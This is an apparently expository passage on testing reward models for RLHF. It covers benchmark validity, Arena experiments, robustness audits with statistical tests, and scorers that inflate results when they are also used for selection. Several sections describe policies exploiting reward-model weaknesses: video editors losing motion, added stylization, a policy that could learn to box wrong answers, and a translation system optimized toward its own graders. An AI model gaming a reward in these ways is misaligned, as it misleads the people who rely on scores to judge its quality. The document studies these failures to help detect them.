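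Benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points among the nine matched reward models, with practically no effect on the trained policy. The benchmark did identify the three reward models that the team had trained on reversed labels. It is useful for rejecting very bad reward models, but in this experiment it couldn't rank the acceptable ones.

The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results of the 17, but they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for the matched group. A developer who picked the top scorer would have gained almost nothing from training. Across the 14 models that were not spoiled, the correlation between benchmark score and training result was about −0.7.

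Two comparisons help separate the effect of the base model from that of the training prompts. One of the Llama-based models was trained on the same preference data as most of the matched group, and its policy reached 56.4, so the base model seems to matter on its own. The two models in the third row had the right base model but were trained only on Skywork's preference data, whose prompts differ from those used in the reinforcement learning. When the team added Tulu's preference data, the result rose to 60.4.

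The models tested here are more closely related than the word "lineage" suggests. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the base model Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favor text written by their own base model or its relatives. That preference may contribute to the poor training results, but it is small and they measured it on fixed responses.

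The experiment was also limited to one starting policy and to reward models that share its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not close the gap, but a different training algorithm might. The results come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out any over-optimization after that point. A developer who trains for a fixed number of steps could therefore get worse results than those in the table.

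Malik and colleagues advise developers to "take the recipe" behind a high-scoring reward model rather than the checkpoint. A team would start from its own policy, or a closely related model, and train a new reward model with the published preference data and settings. It should also include preference pairs on the kinds of prompts it will use in reinforcement learning. This costs more than downloading the checkpoint but much less than collecting new labels, and it works only if the original developer has published the recipe.

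### A test with human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested nine leading reward models by training a policy with each one and asking people to judge the results. They sampled 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the response it scored highest, as the chosen response, with one at a random rank, as the rejected response. They then used direct preference optimization to train a separate copy of the policy on each reward model's pairs. They put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes over six days. The original policy scored 1178 on the site's scale, and the table shows how far above or below that each trained copy scored. All the scores have 95% intervals of about 10 points in either direction.

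| Reward model used to label the pairs | Change in Arena score |
|---|---|
| Athene, 70B | +38 |
| Athene, 8B | +31 |
| InternLM2, 7B | +26 |
| OffsetBias, 8B | +22 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | +11 |
| Skywork, based on Llama 3.1 8B | −2 |
| Skywork, based on Gemma 2 27B | −5 |
| InternLM2, 20B | −5 |
| NVIDIA Nemotron-4, 340B | −6 |

Four of the nine reward models left the policy no better than before training, or slightly worse. One of these was NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model, whose card lists this kind of training as an intended use. Four others clearly improved the policy. Four of the paper's authors had also worked on the two Athene models, which ranked highest, but the voters didn't know which model had written an answer.

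Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with these results. The nine reward models all scored high, so the benchmark could barely distinguish them, and some developers may have tuned their models to it. The best predictor was accuracy on pairs that Arena users had judged earlier. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their own benchmark, but with nine models the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also selected the best measures from many, which tends to inflate the correlations of those selected.

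A reward model's score on its weaker prompt categories predicted the outcome of training better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any single weakness. This is another reason for a validity statement to report results separately for each task.

The reward models in this experiment scored only responses that the original policy had written before training began, so the failures did not come from the policy drifting away from its starting point. Their choices among these ordinary responses evidently did not help the site's users. Over-optimization can also appear within a modest number of samples. On a set of programming problems, many reward models chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew toward 32.

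### A borrowed reward model that worked

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, got much better results with a reward model from a different model family than the policy. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, with Skywork's main V2 reward model, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B. The training prompts were 5,000 ordinary chat requests, only 4.4% of them about mathematics. For comparison, they trained the same policy on 5,000 competition problems with a verifier, a program that checks the final answer against a key. They also repeated the chat training with two smaller reward models from the same Skywork series.

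The table gives scores in percent on two mathematics tests (MATH500 and AIME), a programming test and a test of open-ended conversation.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Chat, Llama-based reward model, 8B | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
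| Chat, Llama-based reward model, 3B | 78.6 | 13.2 | 77.4 | 54.0 |
| Chat, Qwen-based reward model, 4B | 80.0 | 13.0 | 81.7 | 53.5 |

The reward model trailed the verifier by three problems out of 500 on MATH500, although it had never seen a reference answer. The verifier was also slightly ahead on the harder AIME problems. The reward model was far ahead in conversation. That result depends on an LLM judge, but a second judge produced the same ranking, with lower scores throughout. The pattern also held for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy, which rose from 68.4% on MATH500 to 81.0% with the reward model and 82.4% with the verifier.

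These gains are only limited evidence that the reward model can judge mathematics. In a separate run, the chat-trained policy reached 77.2% on MATH500 after one pass through the prompts, while the full run made 15. All eight combinations of prompts and rewards that Yin and colleagues tried ended between 77.6% and 81.0%. The base model probably had most of the ability already, and any sensible reward was enough to bring it out. An analysis of the mistakes partly supports this reading, since reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of problems to 20.0%, while badly formatted answers were rare from the start.

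Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, produced only small gains in mathematics with either reward. Its MATH500 score rose from 43.6% to 47.2% with the reward model and to 46.8% with the verifier. So a borrowed reward model may look better when tested with a base model than with a policy that has less to gain from this kind of training.

### Whether shared lineage explains the difference

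Shared lineage between the reward model and the policy can't explain the success with Qwen. Llama-based and Qwen-based reward models of similar size gave the Qwen policy nearly the same results, and the larger Llama-based one gave the best results in conversation. In the Arena experiment, Skywork's Llama-3.1-8B reward model brought no gain even though it was closely related to the policy, while InternLM2-7B, from an unrelated family, brought one of the largest gains.

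The penalty Malik and colleagues found was consistent across three reward models, but all three had the same base model and trained the same policy. Malik and colleagues also started with a policy that had already been trained on worked examples, whereas Yin's main policy had not. The Skywork V2 reward models were trained on many more preference pairs than the ones Malik and colleagues trained for the test, which may have made the Skywork models less dependent on a close match. None of these experiments varied the factors one at a time.

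The spread of scores is a more general explanation. A reward model can separate the responses of one policy clearly and give nearly equal scores to those of another. It may be more likely to work well with a related policy, but this isn't guaranteed. If that is right, a tester learns more from measuring the spread and accuracy of scores on the policy's own responses than from checking whether the two models are related. A different lineage is a good reason to run that test, but it isn't enough reason to reject a reward model.

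### Training runs that went wrong

A reward model used outside its scope can harm the model it trains. PickScore predicts which of two still images people will prefer. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) reports that using it to train Wan2.1-1.3B, a text-to-video model, lowered the overall score on VBench-2.0, a broad test of video quality, from 52.99 to 49.62. Creativity dropped from 53.79 to 35.97, and diversity from 58.6 to 29.5. Reward models trained on people's image preferences can favor particular visual styles, and the video model began to add stylization that the prompts had not requested.

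These numbers come from the best checkpoint. With more training, the overall score dropped far below that of the original model. VideoAlign, a reward model made for video, did better at first, raising the score to 53.55, but its matching scope only delayed the decline.

The mismatch may not account for the whole loss. Two other training methods also lowered the overall score, to 50.27 and 50.64, and the researchers were comparing all of these methods with their own. Some parts of the test improved with PickScore, such as physics, which rose from 48.40 to 51.13. The score for rational motion, where an image scorer might seem most likely to fail, barely changed. The large drop in diversity is harder to attribute to other causes, since it was far greater than the drop to 52.4 with VideoAlign.

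Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, trained two video editors with VideoScore, a reward model for video quality. Motion in the edited videos fell by 21% with one editor and 42% with the other, while a measure of how well the videos matched the instructions improved slightly. For example, if the instruction was to change a walking person's clothes, the person might also slow down or stop in the edited video.

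The team had some warning from a simple test on fixed videos. They made three versions of each edited video with less and less motion, ending in a frozen picture. VideoScore gave its top score to one of these versions in 80% of cases. A random choice among the four videos would pick one of them 75% of the time, so VideoScore seems insensitive to motion rather than strongly biased against it. People preferred the original to the two partly slowed versions in 96% and 98% of votes.

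A second reward, which combined measures of appearance with one of consistency between frames, favored a version with less motion 97% of the time. This bias makes sense because a frozen video is perfectly consistent. Training with this reward cut motion by 61% in one editor but raised it by 19% in the other, which Li and colleagues tested on only eight source videos. The same fault in a reward can apparently affect policies differently. When they used best-of-N to choose among the editors' ordinary outputs, they saw no comparable loss of motion, so testing with best-of-N alone would have missed the problem.

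### Tests before a full training run

A team can start by sampling about 16 responses from the starting policy to each of a few hundred of its own training prompts. People or answer checks then label some pairs of these responses, so that the team can measure the reward model's accuracy on the text it will score first. The team can also use the samples to measure how much scores vary among responses to the same prompt. If scores barely vary for most prompts, compared with those of other reward models on the same scale, training will probably be slow.

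The team can then sample more responses to some prompts, for example N = 64 and N = 256, and grade the highest-scoring response with a measure that was not used to train the reward model. If quality falls as N grows, the team has found over-optimization without training anything. If quality keeps rising, the result supports using the reward model for best-of-N sampling up to the largest N tested, but a training run may still optimize the score more strongly than that.

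The last step is a short training run, preferably with a second reward model for comparison. The independent measure should cover qualities that the reward might ignore, such as diversity in generated text or motion in video. The team should report results for both the final checkpoint and the best one. They should also report the starting policy, the training algorithm, the number of updates and any penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Without these details, a later user can't tell whether their own run resembles the one that worked. The team can continue the same measurements during the full run.

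## Auditing sensitivity to wording and format

A reward model may rank two responses correctly when the prompt is cleanly written but incorrectly when the same prompt contains typing errors or ends in a stray web link. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes a way to test for this. A tester takes preference pairs with known labels, alters them in realistic ways that should not change which response is better, and checks whether the reward model becomes less confident in the better response.

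### Confidence and suitability

Confidence here is the Bradley-Terry probability that the better response wins, which is 0.73 if the two responses score 2 and 1. If typing errors in the prompt change the scores to 1.6 and 1.2, confidence drops to 0.60, but an accuracy test would show no change because the ranking is still right.

Zang and colleagues call a reward model suitable for an alteration if its average confidence falls by no more than a margin m:

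mean(C) − mean(C′) ≤ m,

where C is the confidence in each pair before the alteration and C′ the confidence after it. "Suitability" is therefore a narrow term. It refers to one kind of alteration and one set of pairs, and a suitable model in this sense may still be a poor choice for the job.

The audit calculates two numbers from the falls in confidence, dᵢ = Cᵢ − C′ᵢ. The effect size is the mean fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls:

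e = mean(d) / sd(d).

The other number is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the alteration has no systematic effect. In that case, a fall of 0.05 on a pair could just as easily have been a rise of 0.05. The sign-flip permutation test therefore flips the signs of the falls at random many times and counts how often the mean fall is at least as large as the observed one.

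For example, six pairs might have falls of 0.10, 0.05, 0.12, −0.02, 0.08 and 0.03, where the negative number is a rise. The mean is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.051, so the effect size is about 1.18. Six numbers have 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of signs. Only the observed pattern and the one in which all six are falls give a mean of 0.06 or more, so the p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

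With over a hundred pairs there are too many patterns to list, so the tester samples B of them at random. If c of these are at least as extreme as the real one, then

p = (c + 1) / (B + 1).

If 31 of 999 sampled patterns are at least as extreme as the observed one, p is (31 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.032. Adding 1 to both counts prevents p from being zero when the sample misses the extreme patterns.

An ordinary t-test assumes that the falls in score roughly follow a bell curve, but Zang and colleagues found that they often do not. The sign-flip test assumes only that a harmless alteration is equally likely to raise or lower a score by a given amount.

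### Choosing the margin and the number of pairs

The audit rejects a model only if p is below the threshold and the effect size is above m. Zang and colleagues set no default for m, because the loss a user can tolerate depends on the use.

The definition of suitability compares the margin m with a fall in confidence, but the decision rule compares it with the effect size, which has different units. In the example above, with a margin of 0.1, the model would pass under the definition, since the mean fall is 0.06, but fail under the decision rule, since the effect size is 1.18. The effect size can also be large when the fall is small but consistent. If confidence fell by between 0.001 and 0.003 on every pair, the effect size would probably be above 2, though nobody would notice the loss in practice. A tester should report both the mean fall and the effect size, and state which one the margin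 applies to.

Nearly every model passes a small test. With four pairs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/16, so no model could fail at the 0.05 threshold. A tester needs about 155 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.2, and about 620 for an effect size of 0.1. These figures are for a single alteration, and testing several requires more pairs.

### Why ten alterations need a correction

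Zang and colleagues use ten alterations. Five change the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or appending a random username. The other five change the responses, for example by replacing words with synonyms or translating the text.

Each test at the 0.05 threshold has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the ten tests were independent and no alteration did any harm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Auditing 26 models this way takes 260 tests, which would produce about 13 false alarms.

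The usual remedy for false alarms from running many tests is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits their expected share among the results it flags. It finds the largest k such that at least k of the L p-values are no higher than 0.05 × k/L, then flags the results with the k smallest p-values. Suppose four of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.025 and 0.045, and the rest are above 0.2. All four are below 0.05, but the procedure flags only the first two, because the limit is 0.010 for k = 2 and 0.015 for k = 3.

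Zang and colleagues modify the procedure to allow for differences between groups of alterations. They divide each limit by an estimate of the probability that the alteration is harmless. If the four low p-values all came from alterations to the responses, and the estimate for that group was 0.5, the limit for k = 3 would double to 0.030 and the third result would count too.

### The audit of 26 reward models

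The main audit used pairs of responses from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), most of them written by GPT-4o. In chat, the worse response contains a deliberate factual error. In mathematics and code, answer keys and program tests determine which response is correct. In the safety pairs, the better response either refuses a harmful request or helpfully answers a harmless one that sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

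The table shows how many of the 26 models had a statistically significant fall in confidence. Markdown is a simple code for headings, lists and bold text.

| Alteration | Chat (129 pairs) | Mathematics (529) | Code (228) | Safety, harmless requests (157) | Safety, harmful requests (284) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: quotation marks around it | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Prompt: extra spaces at punctuation | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
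| Prompt: random username added | 12 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 10 |
| Prompt: random web link added | 13 | 4 | 1 | 13 | 6 |
| Prompt: typing errors | 11 | 7 | 4 | 17 | 11 |
| Responses: longer | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Responses: Markdown structure | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Responses: synonyms | 20 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 17 |
| Responses: translation | 22 | 5 | 4 | 16 | 13 |
| Responses: translation with Markdown structure | 11 | 1 | 2 | 14 | 10 |
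| Total, out of 260 tests | 107 | 28 | 16 | 113 | 90 |

Zang and colleagues write that 21 of the 26 models failed to stay suitable in chat under both kinds of alteration, but their results for individual models show significant falls under both kinds for 15 models and under at least one kind for 22. By either count, most models had some weakness. The four with no significant falls in chat included two large Skywork models built on Gemma 2.

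Synonyms and translation had the largest negative effects in chat, where they significantly lowered the confidence of 20 and 22 models, respectively. Zang and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on particular words than on meaning. The translation result is consistent with multilingual benchmarks, on which reward models perform worse outside English.

### Alterations that change the answer

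Another possible explanation is that some alterations changed more than the wording. The two responses in a chat pair may differ by a single word, and a rewrite can easily blur or remove that difference. In one pair from *RM-Bench*, for example, the right answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says entanglement.

Two of the examples that Zang and colleagues print show that rewording a response can change whether it is correct. In the synonym example, the original response calls the Danish dish flæskesteg a roast beef dish, though it is made from pork. The altered response corrects this by describing it as roasted pork belly. If that error made the original the worse response, a reward model should become less confident in its preference after the change. In the example of a longer response, the original correctly works out that if the first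 of a month is a Monday, the twenty-third is a Tuesday, but the longer version gives Wednesday.

Two examples are too few to tell how often this happened, but both come from alterations that involve rewriting the text. Adding a username or a web link to the end of a prompt leaves the responses unchanged, so the drops under those alterations are cleaner evidence of a fault in the reward model. Anyone who repeats the audit should read a sample of the altered pairs to check that the labels still hold, particularly for synonyms, longer responses and translations.

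### Are mathematics and code steadier?

Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are robust in objective subjects and brittle in subjective ones. The table's totals for *RM-Bench* support this, with 28 significant falls in mathematics and 16 in code, against 107 in chat. A shortage of pairs can't explain the low count in mathematics. Before any correction, an effect size of about 0.07 is enough for significance with the 529 mathematics pairs, while the 129 chat pairs require about 0.14.

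However, this conclusion didn't hold when Zang and colleagues repeated the mathematics audit with pairs from RewardBench 2. The number of significant falls increased from 28 to 96, and the number of models with at least one increased from 10 to 21. They still describe the models as generally robust in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with those counts.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in an earlier audit, *reWordBench*. They applied 28 alterations to pairs from the original RewardBench and measured the drop in accuracy. A reward model they trained in the standard way lost 20.7 percentage points on reasoning (mathematics and code), 15.3 on ordinary chat and 9.2 on safety.

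Wu and colleagues' choice of alterations helps explain the difference. In RewardBench, every correct mathematical solution puts its final answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under a heading, so a reward model can pick the right solution by its layout. When they swapped the two layouts, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. In some of the code pairs, they added the comment "bad" to each line of the correct program and "good" to each line of the incorrect one. These changes are harsher than a typing error, and ordinary users would not add such comments. The layout result is more worrying because a policy could learn to box its wrong answers.

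A subject is therefore too broad a unit for a claim about steadiness. The claim should name the pairs and the alterations.

### One model in three domains

An audit result can depend heavily on the domain. For FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, an open reward model built on Llama 3, none of the ten alterations significantly lowered the model's confidence in code, where the largest effect size was 0.13. On harmless requests that sound alarming, eight of the ten significantly lowered it, with effect sizes from 0.20 for quotation marks to 1.11 for translation.

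Zang and colleagues describe this as a safety vulnerability. For harmful requests, however, none of the alterations significantly lowered the model's confidence, and several raised it. More specifically, quotation marks, usernames and web links moved its scores toward refusal in general, making it more confident in refusals of harmful requests and less confident in helpful answers to harmless ones. That might be tolerable in a filter for dangerous content, but it would be a problem in training a general assistant, which might learn to refuse ordinary questions that contain a link.

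The three InternLM2 models had the reverse problem. They showed no significant drops on harmless requests, but at least nine of the ten alterations lowered their confidence in refusing harmful ones. A single safety score would make these models look similar to FsfairX, even though their errors would push a policy in the opposite direction.

### Whether the audit predicts training results

Zang and colleagues also tested whether a high-risk audit result predicts worse training. They chose ten reward models from the chat audit, five with low risk and five with high risk, and used each to train two policies from the same Llama 3 8B starting model. One policy trained on clean data and the other on altered prompts, with instructions that led it to respond in the altered styles. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers to 100 prompts, ignoring differences in style, format, length and language.

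Reward models that lost more confidence in the audit generally produced policies that were harmed more by the alterations. The rank correlation between a reward model's risk in the audit and the win rate of the policy trained on altered data was −0.881. The change in the reward models' accuracy under the same alterations was a much weaker predictor, with a correlation of −0.261 that was not statistically significant.

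The choice of models accounts for much of the strong correlation. An audit that separated the five low-risk models from the five high-risk ones, but ordered the models within each group at random, would still have an expected correlation of about −0.76. A set of ten models that included average ones would be a harder test and might well give a weaker correlation. The comparison with accuracy is also uneven, because Zang and colleagues picked the models for extreme audit results, not for extreme changes in accuracy.

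The training conditions also closely matched the audit, since the policies trained on the chat data from *RM-Bench* and met the same kinds of alteration. The experiment therefore supports the fairly modest claim that a reward model sensitive to these alterations in a test will also be sensitive to them in training. It can't show whether the audit predicts trouble with other alterations, such as regional dialects or text copied from a scanned page. The LLM judge's results are also somewhat uncertain, since a win rate near 50% over 100 comparisons has a standard error of about five percentage points.

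The win rate also compares only two policies trained with the same reward model, one from altered data and one from unaltered data. If both were equally bad, the policy from altered data would win about half the time and the reward model would look robust. The experiment therefore doesn't show which reward model produces the best policy.

Wu and colleagues provide some separate evidence that steadier scores help. They trained one reward model in the standard way and another to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. They then used each model, on unaltered prompts, to pick the best of 64 answers or to select training data for a policy. An LLM judge preferred the results from the steadier model in up to 59% of cases. This gain is useful but much smaller than a correlation of −0.881 might suggest.

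### Steady and wrong

A reward model passes the audit if its confidence doesn't fall, however low that confidence was at the start. Tulu-2-DPO-13B had no significant falls in confidence in mathematics or code under any of the ten alterations, but it had almost no ability to lose. Liu and colleagues measured its accuracy at 51.4% in mathematics and 51.8% in code, where guessing gives 50%. FsfairX's pass in code is similarly unimpressive, since its accuracy there was 54.8%, compared with 88.7% on safety, where the audit found its worst falls.

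Code probably looked so steady overall partly because reward models judge it only slightly better than chance. None of the 20 best reward models in *RM-Bench* reached 60% accuracy on code. A model that is close to guessing will have confidence near 0.5 or make errors in both directions, and in either case an alteration can't lower its accuracy much.

Training for steadiness can even make a reward model less accurate. To train their steadier model, Wu and colleagues used the loss

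(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

where s is the human rating of response y, ỹ is a paraphrase of y, and α, which they set to 10, controls how strongly the training penalizes a difference between the two scores. If α were extremely large, the easiest solution would be to give every response the same score, which would be perfectly steady and useless.

At α = 10 the results were mixed. On altered pairs, accuracy rose by 3.2 to 4.3 points in chat, hard chat and reasoning. In safety, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.9% on the original pairs and from 75.3% to 73.1% on the altered ones. Because it fell more on the original pairs, the drop caused by the alterations shrank from 9.2 points to 5.8. Wu and colleagues point out that their training data had no explicit safety examples. A tester who looked only at the drop would have recommended the model that was less accurate on safety pairs, so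 testers should always report accuracy before and after the alteration as well.

An average can also hide large changes. If an alteration raises confidence by 0.3 on half of the pairs and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, the mean fall is zero and the model passes, even though many of its rankings may have flipped. The share of pairs on which the preferred response changes would show how many did.

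Reward Auditor applies each alteration to both responses in a pair, so both become longer or both gain Markdown. But in best-of-N and reinforcement learning, a wrong answer often competes with a right one in a different style. Liu and colleagues tested this by writing every response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. In chat, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored the right answer higher 80.0% of the time when both responses had the same style, 94.7% when the right one was more elaborate, and only 33.9% when the wrong one was more elaborate.

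## Using a reward model as an evaluation measure

Researchers also report reward model scores as findings, for example that one chatbot averages 2.1 and another 1.8, or that 85% of a system's answers pass a cutoff. If these scores are wrong, later steps are unlikely to correct them, whereas a separate test can still reveal errors in scores used for training. Correctly ranking two answers to the same prompt is also not enough to support such findings.

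### Averages, win rates and cutoffs

Suppose a team compares systems A and B on ten prompts. B's answer scores 0.2 higher on nine of them, and A's scores 3 higher on the tenth. A's average is 0.12 higher, but B wins 90% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.2 means about 55% of labelers would pick B's answer, and a gap of 3 means about 95% would pick A's. Over all ten prompts, the predicted votes split almost evenly.

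Suppose a team uses a reward model to compare systems A and B on ten pairs of answers. Even if the model ranks every pair correctly, the team could report a win for A, a win for B or a tie, depending on how it summarizes the scores. The gap between two scores indicates how predictably labelers would choose one answer, not how much better that answer is. The predicted share of labeler votes is therefore the summary closest to what the model learned. The team should choose a summary before it sees the results.

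Comparing average scores is riskier when the systems answer different prompts, because training leaves all the scores for a given prompt free to shift by a constant. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used ArmoRM scores to choose training data from Magpie, a family of datasets in which language models write both the prompts and the responses. Responses from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters often scored higher than responses from models with 70 billion. The team attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and subtracted 0.1 from the smallest model's scores and 0.05 from those of one of the larger models. But each model had written its own prompts, so differences between the prompts could also have caused the discrepancy. The adjustment may be good enough for filtering data, but it couldn't support a claim that the larger models write better responses, because the team chose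 the offsets to produce that order.

A pass rate needs a cutoff that means the same thing for every kind of prompt it covers. Zhou and colleagues found that scores shift between languages, so a single cutoff does not meet this condition when the prompts are in different languages.

Benchmarks rarely test these properties. RewardBench 2 comes close with 102 prompts that each have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", though it compares only answers to the same prompt. Malik and colleagues check whether every right answer outscores every wrong one, and whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Skywork's main V2 model had the highest overall score but scored 81.2 on these prompts, while an LLM judge with a lower overall score reached 90.6.

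Machine translation researchers test separately for segment-level accuracy, which is how often a scorer ranks individual pairs of outputs correctly, and system-level accuracy, which is how well it ranks whole systems (Gehrmann, 2025, *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*). A scorer can do well on one and poorly on the other. Gehrmann describes RewardBench 2 as closer to a system-level test. That seems backwards, because RewardBench 2 only requires a scorer to find the best answer to each prompt. A team that wants to compare chatbots needs evidence that the scorer ranks chatbots as people would.

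### General judges and specialized metrics

Translation researchers call an automatic scorer a metric. Gehrmann argues that metrics and reward models do much the same job, but that the people who build them rarely read one another's work. In his analysis of papers from 2021 to 2025, citations between the fields made up less than 10% of the total. He ran two small tests to show what each field could learn from the other.

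The first used the harder translation pairs from M-RewardBench, those where the two translations are close in quality. Gehrmann added CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter metric from 2022, and compared it with the two best LLM judges. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Scorer | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
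| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi, the small metric, did best on English to Chinese, and Gehrmann presents this as a sign that good tools already existed. But it did much worse than both judges on Chinese to English. If each direction has 100 pairs, as the English-to-German set does, its six-point lead over GPT-4o on English to Chinese could easily be chance, while its 18-point deficit on Chinese to English probably isn't. Someone who knew only that CometKiwi was "a translation metric" would not know that it was so much weaker in one direction.

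The second test used SEAHORSE, a large set of human judgments about summaries in several languages. Gehrmann gave LLM judges the same instructions as the human raters and had them decide whether a source article supported each of 7,793 summaries. The judges' verdicts correlated with the human ones at 0.42 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 for a metric trained on SEAHORSE data. The metric had an advantage because it had learned from the same raters' habits. Its result also appears to come from the original SEAHORSE paper, so it may cover the full test set of 18,330 summaries.

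The judges agreed with the human labels 70% to 74% of the time, about as often as two human raters agreed with each other (73%). Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time. They evidently shared many of their errors, so a second judge's agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Both tests used prompted LLM judges rather than open reward models that output a number, although Gehrmann presents the second as evidence that reward models can underperform. Only a partial comparison is available for the open models. On the hard English-to-German pairs, CometKiwi scored 68% and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B scored 60%, a difference that could also be due to chance.

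Gehrmann also argues, independently of these tests, that a metric usually measures one quality under a published definition, so that different organizations can understand its scores. A reward model for training, however, has to cover everything its developer wants, including which requests to refuse and what language counts as offensive. Those choices depend on the product and the organization's policies. He concludes that such reward models are "inherently not comparable" and questions the value of general benchmarks for them.

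A bank and a publisher of crime novels could both have excellent reward models that disagree about whether to refuse a request for a detailed description of a fraud, and no shared benchmark could settle which is right. A shared benchmark is more plausible for qualities such as arithmetic, where the correct answer doesn't depend on who is asking. Two reward models can also be compared on one stated criterion, if people have labeled the test responses by that criterion. A paper that reports scores from a company's reward model should therefore give the policy behind the model's labels, or readers won't know what a higher score means.

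### Selecting and grading with the same scorer

A reward model gives inflated results when a team uses it both to choose outputs and to grade them. Suppose each score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Picking the best of 16 answers by score raises the average score by 2.50 but the average quality by only 1.25, so a team that reported the score would claim twice its real gain. A second reward model on the same scale, with errors unrelated to the first model's, would measure the gain correctly. If the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the measured gain would be 1.87.

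In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem metric interference and measure it in translation. They generated 20 candidate translations of each text, scored each candidate with a metric that treated the others as reference translations, and kept the one with the best expected score. The table shows results for English-to-Chinese translation. COMET and BLEURT are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, while chrF and BLEU count characters or words shared with a human translation.

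| Metric used to choose | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

Each neural metric improved clearly when it was used to choose the translations, while the other three measures fell. These drops don't prove that the translations got worse, because counts of shared words penalize good translations that use different wording, and another neural metric, MetricX, improved in both cases. Earlier human evaluations also favored this way of choosing translations. The selection may well have helped, but the metric used to make it overstates the improvement. Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion when they compared COMET scores with human scores.

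Evaluating with a scorer related to the one used for selection only partly solves the problem of inflated scores. COMET and BLEURT have similar training data, and their scores for individual translations have a correlation of 0.75. When translations were selected with BLEURT, their COMET scores were still too high relative to chrF, though by less than when they were selected with COMET. LLM judges have the same problem. Selecting Chinese-to-English translations with the judge Prometheus 2 raised their average Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered their COMET score from 81.58 to 80.78.

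Filtering training data with a metric caused fewer problems. Pombal and colleagues trained small translation models on 80,000 examples, chosen from a pool of 10 million either at random or with one of three metrics. Filtering beat random selection on most measures. But metrics tended to give the highest scores to models trained on data selected with the same metric or a related one, so it wasn't possible to tell from the results which filter was best.

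The 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT25), which compares translation systems every year, provides an example from outside the laboratory. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one of the 16 language pairs that people also evaluated. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning with two scorers, XCOMET-XXL and an LLM judge using a method called GEMBA. For most languages, the automatic ranking combined five scorers, including a smaller XCOMET model and two other LLM judges that used GEMBA.

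Human raters placed the system lower in most languages. It shared ranks 8 to 12 from English to Japanese and scored 63.2 out of 100 from English to Icelandic, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77.6. It still shared first place in Italian and Korean, and it was the best entry in ten language pairs among openly licensed models with at most 20 billion parameters.

Kocmi and colleagues say only that Shy-hunyuan-MT's training "may" explain the difference between its automatic and human rankings, and two of their results suggest other causes. For Maasai, the automatic ranking used only chrF++, which measures character and word overlap and is not among the training scorers they name. Shy-hunyuan-MT still ranked first on chrF++ but only sixth with human raters. In Egyptian Arabic, raters gave it 3.2 and GPT-4.1 77.0, but several other systems with high automatic ranks also scored below 4. The raters probably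 applied a requirement that the automatic scorers missed, perhaps that the text be in the Egyptian dialect.

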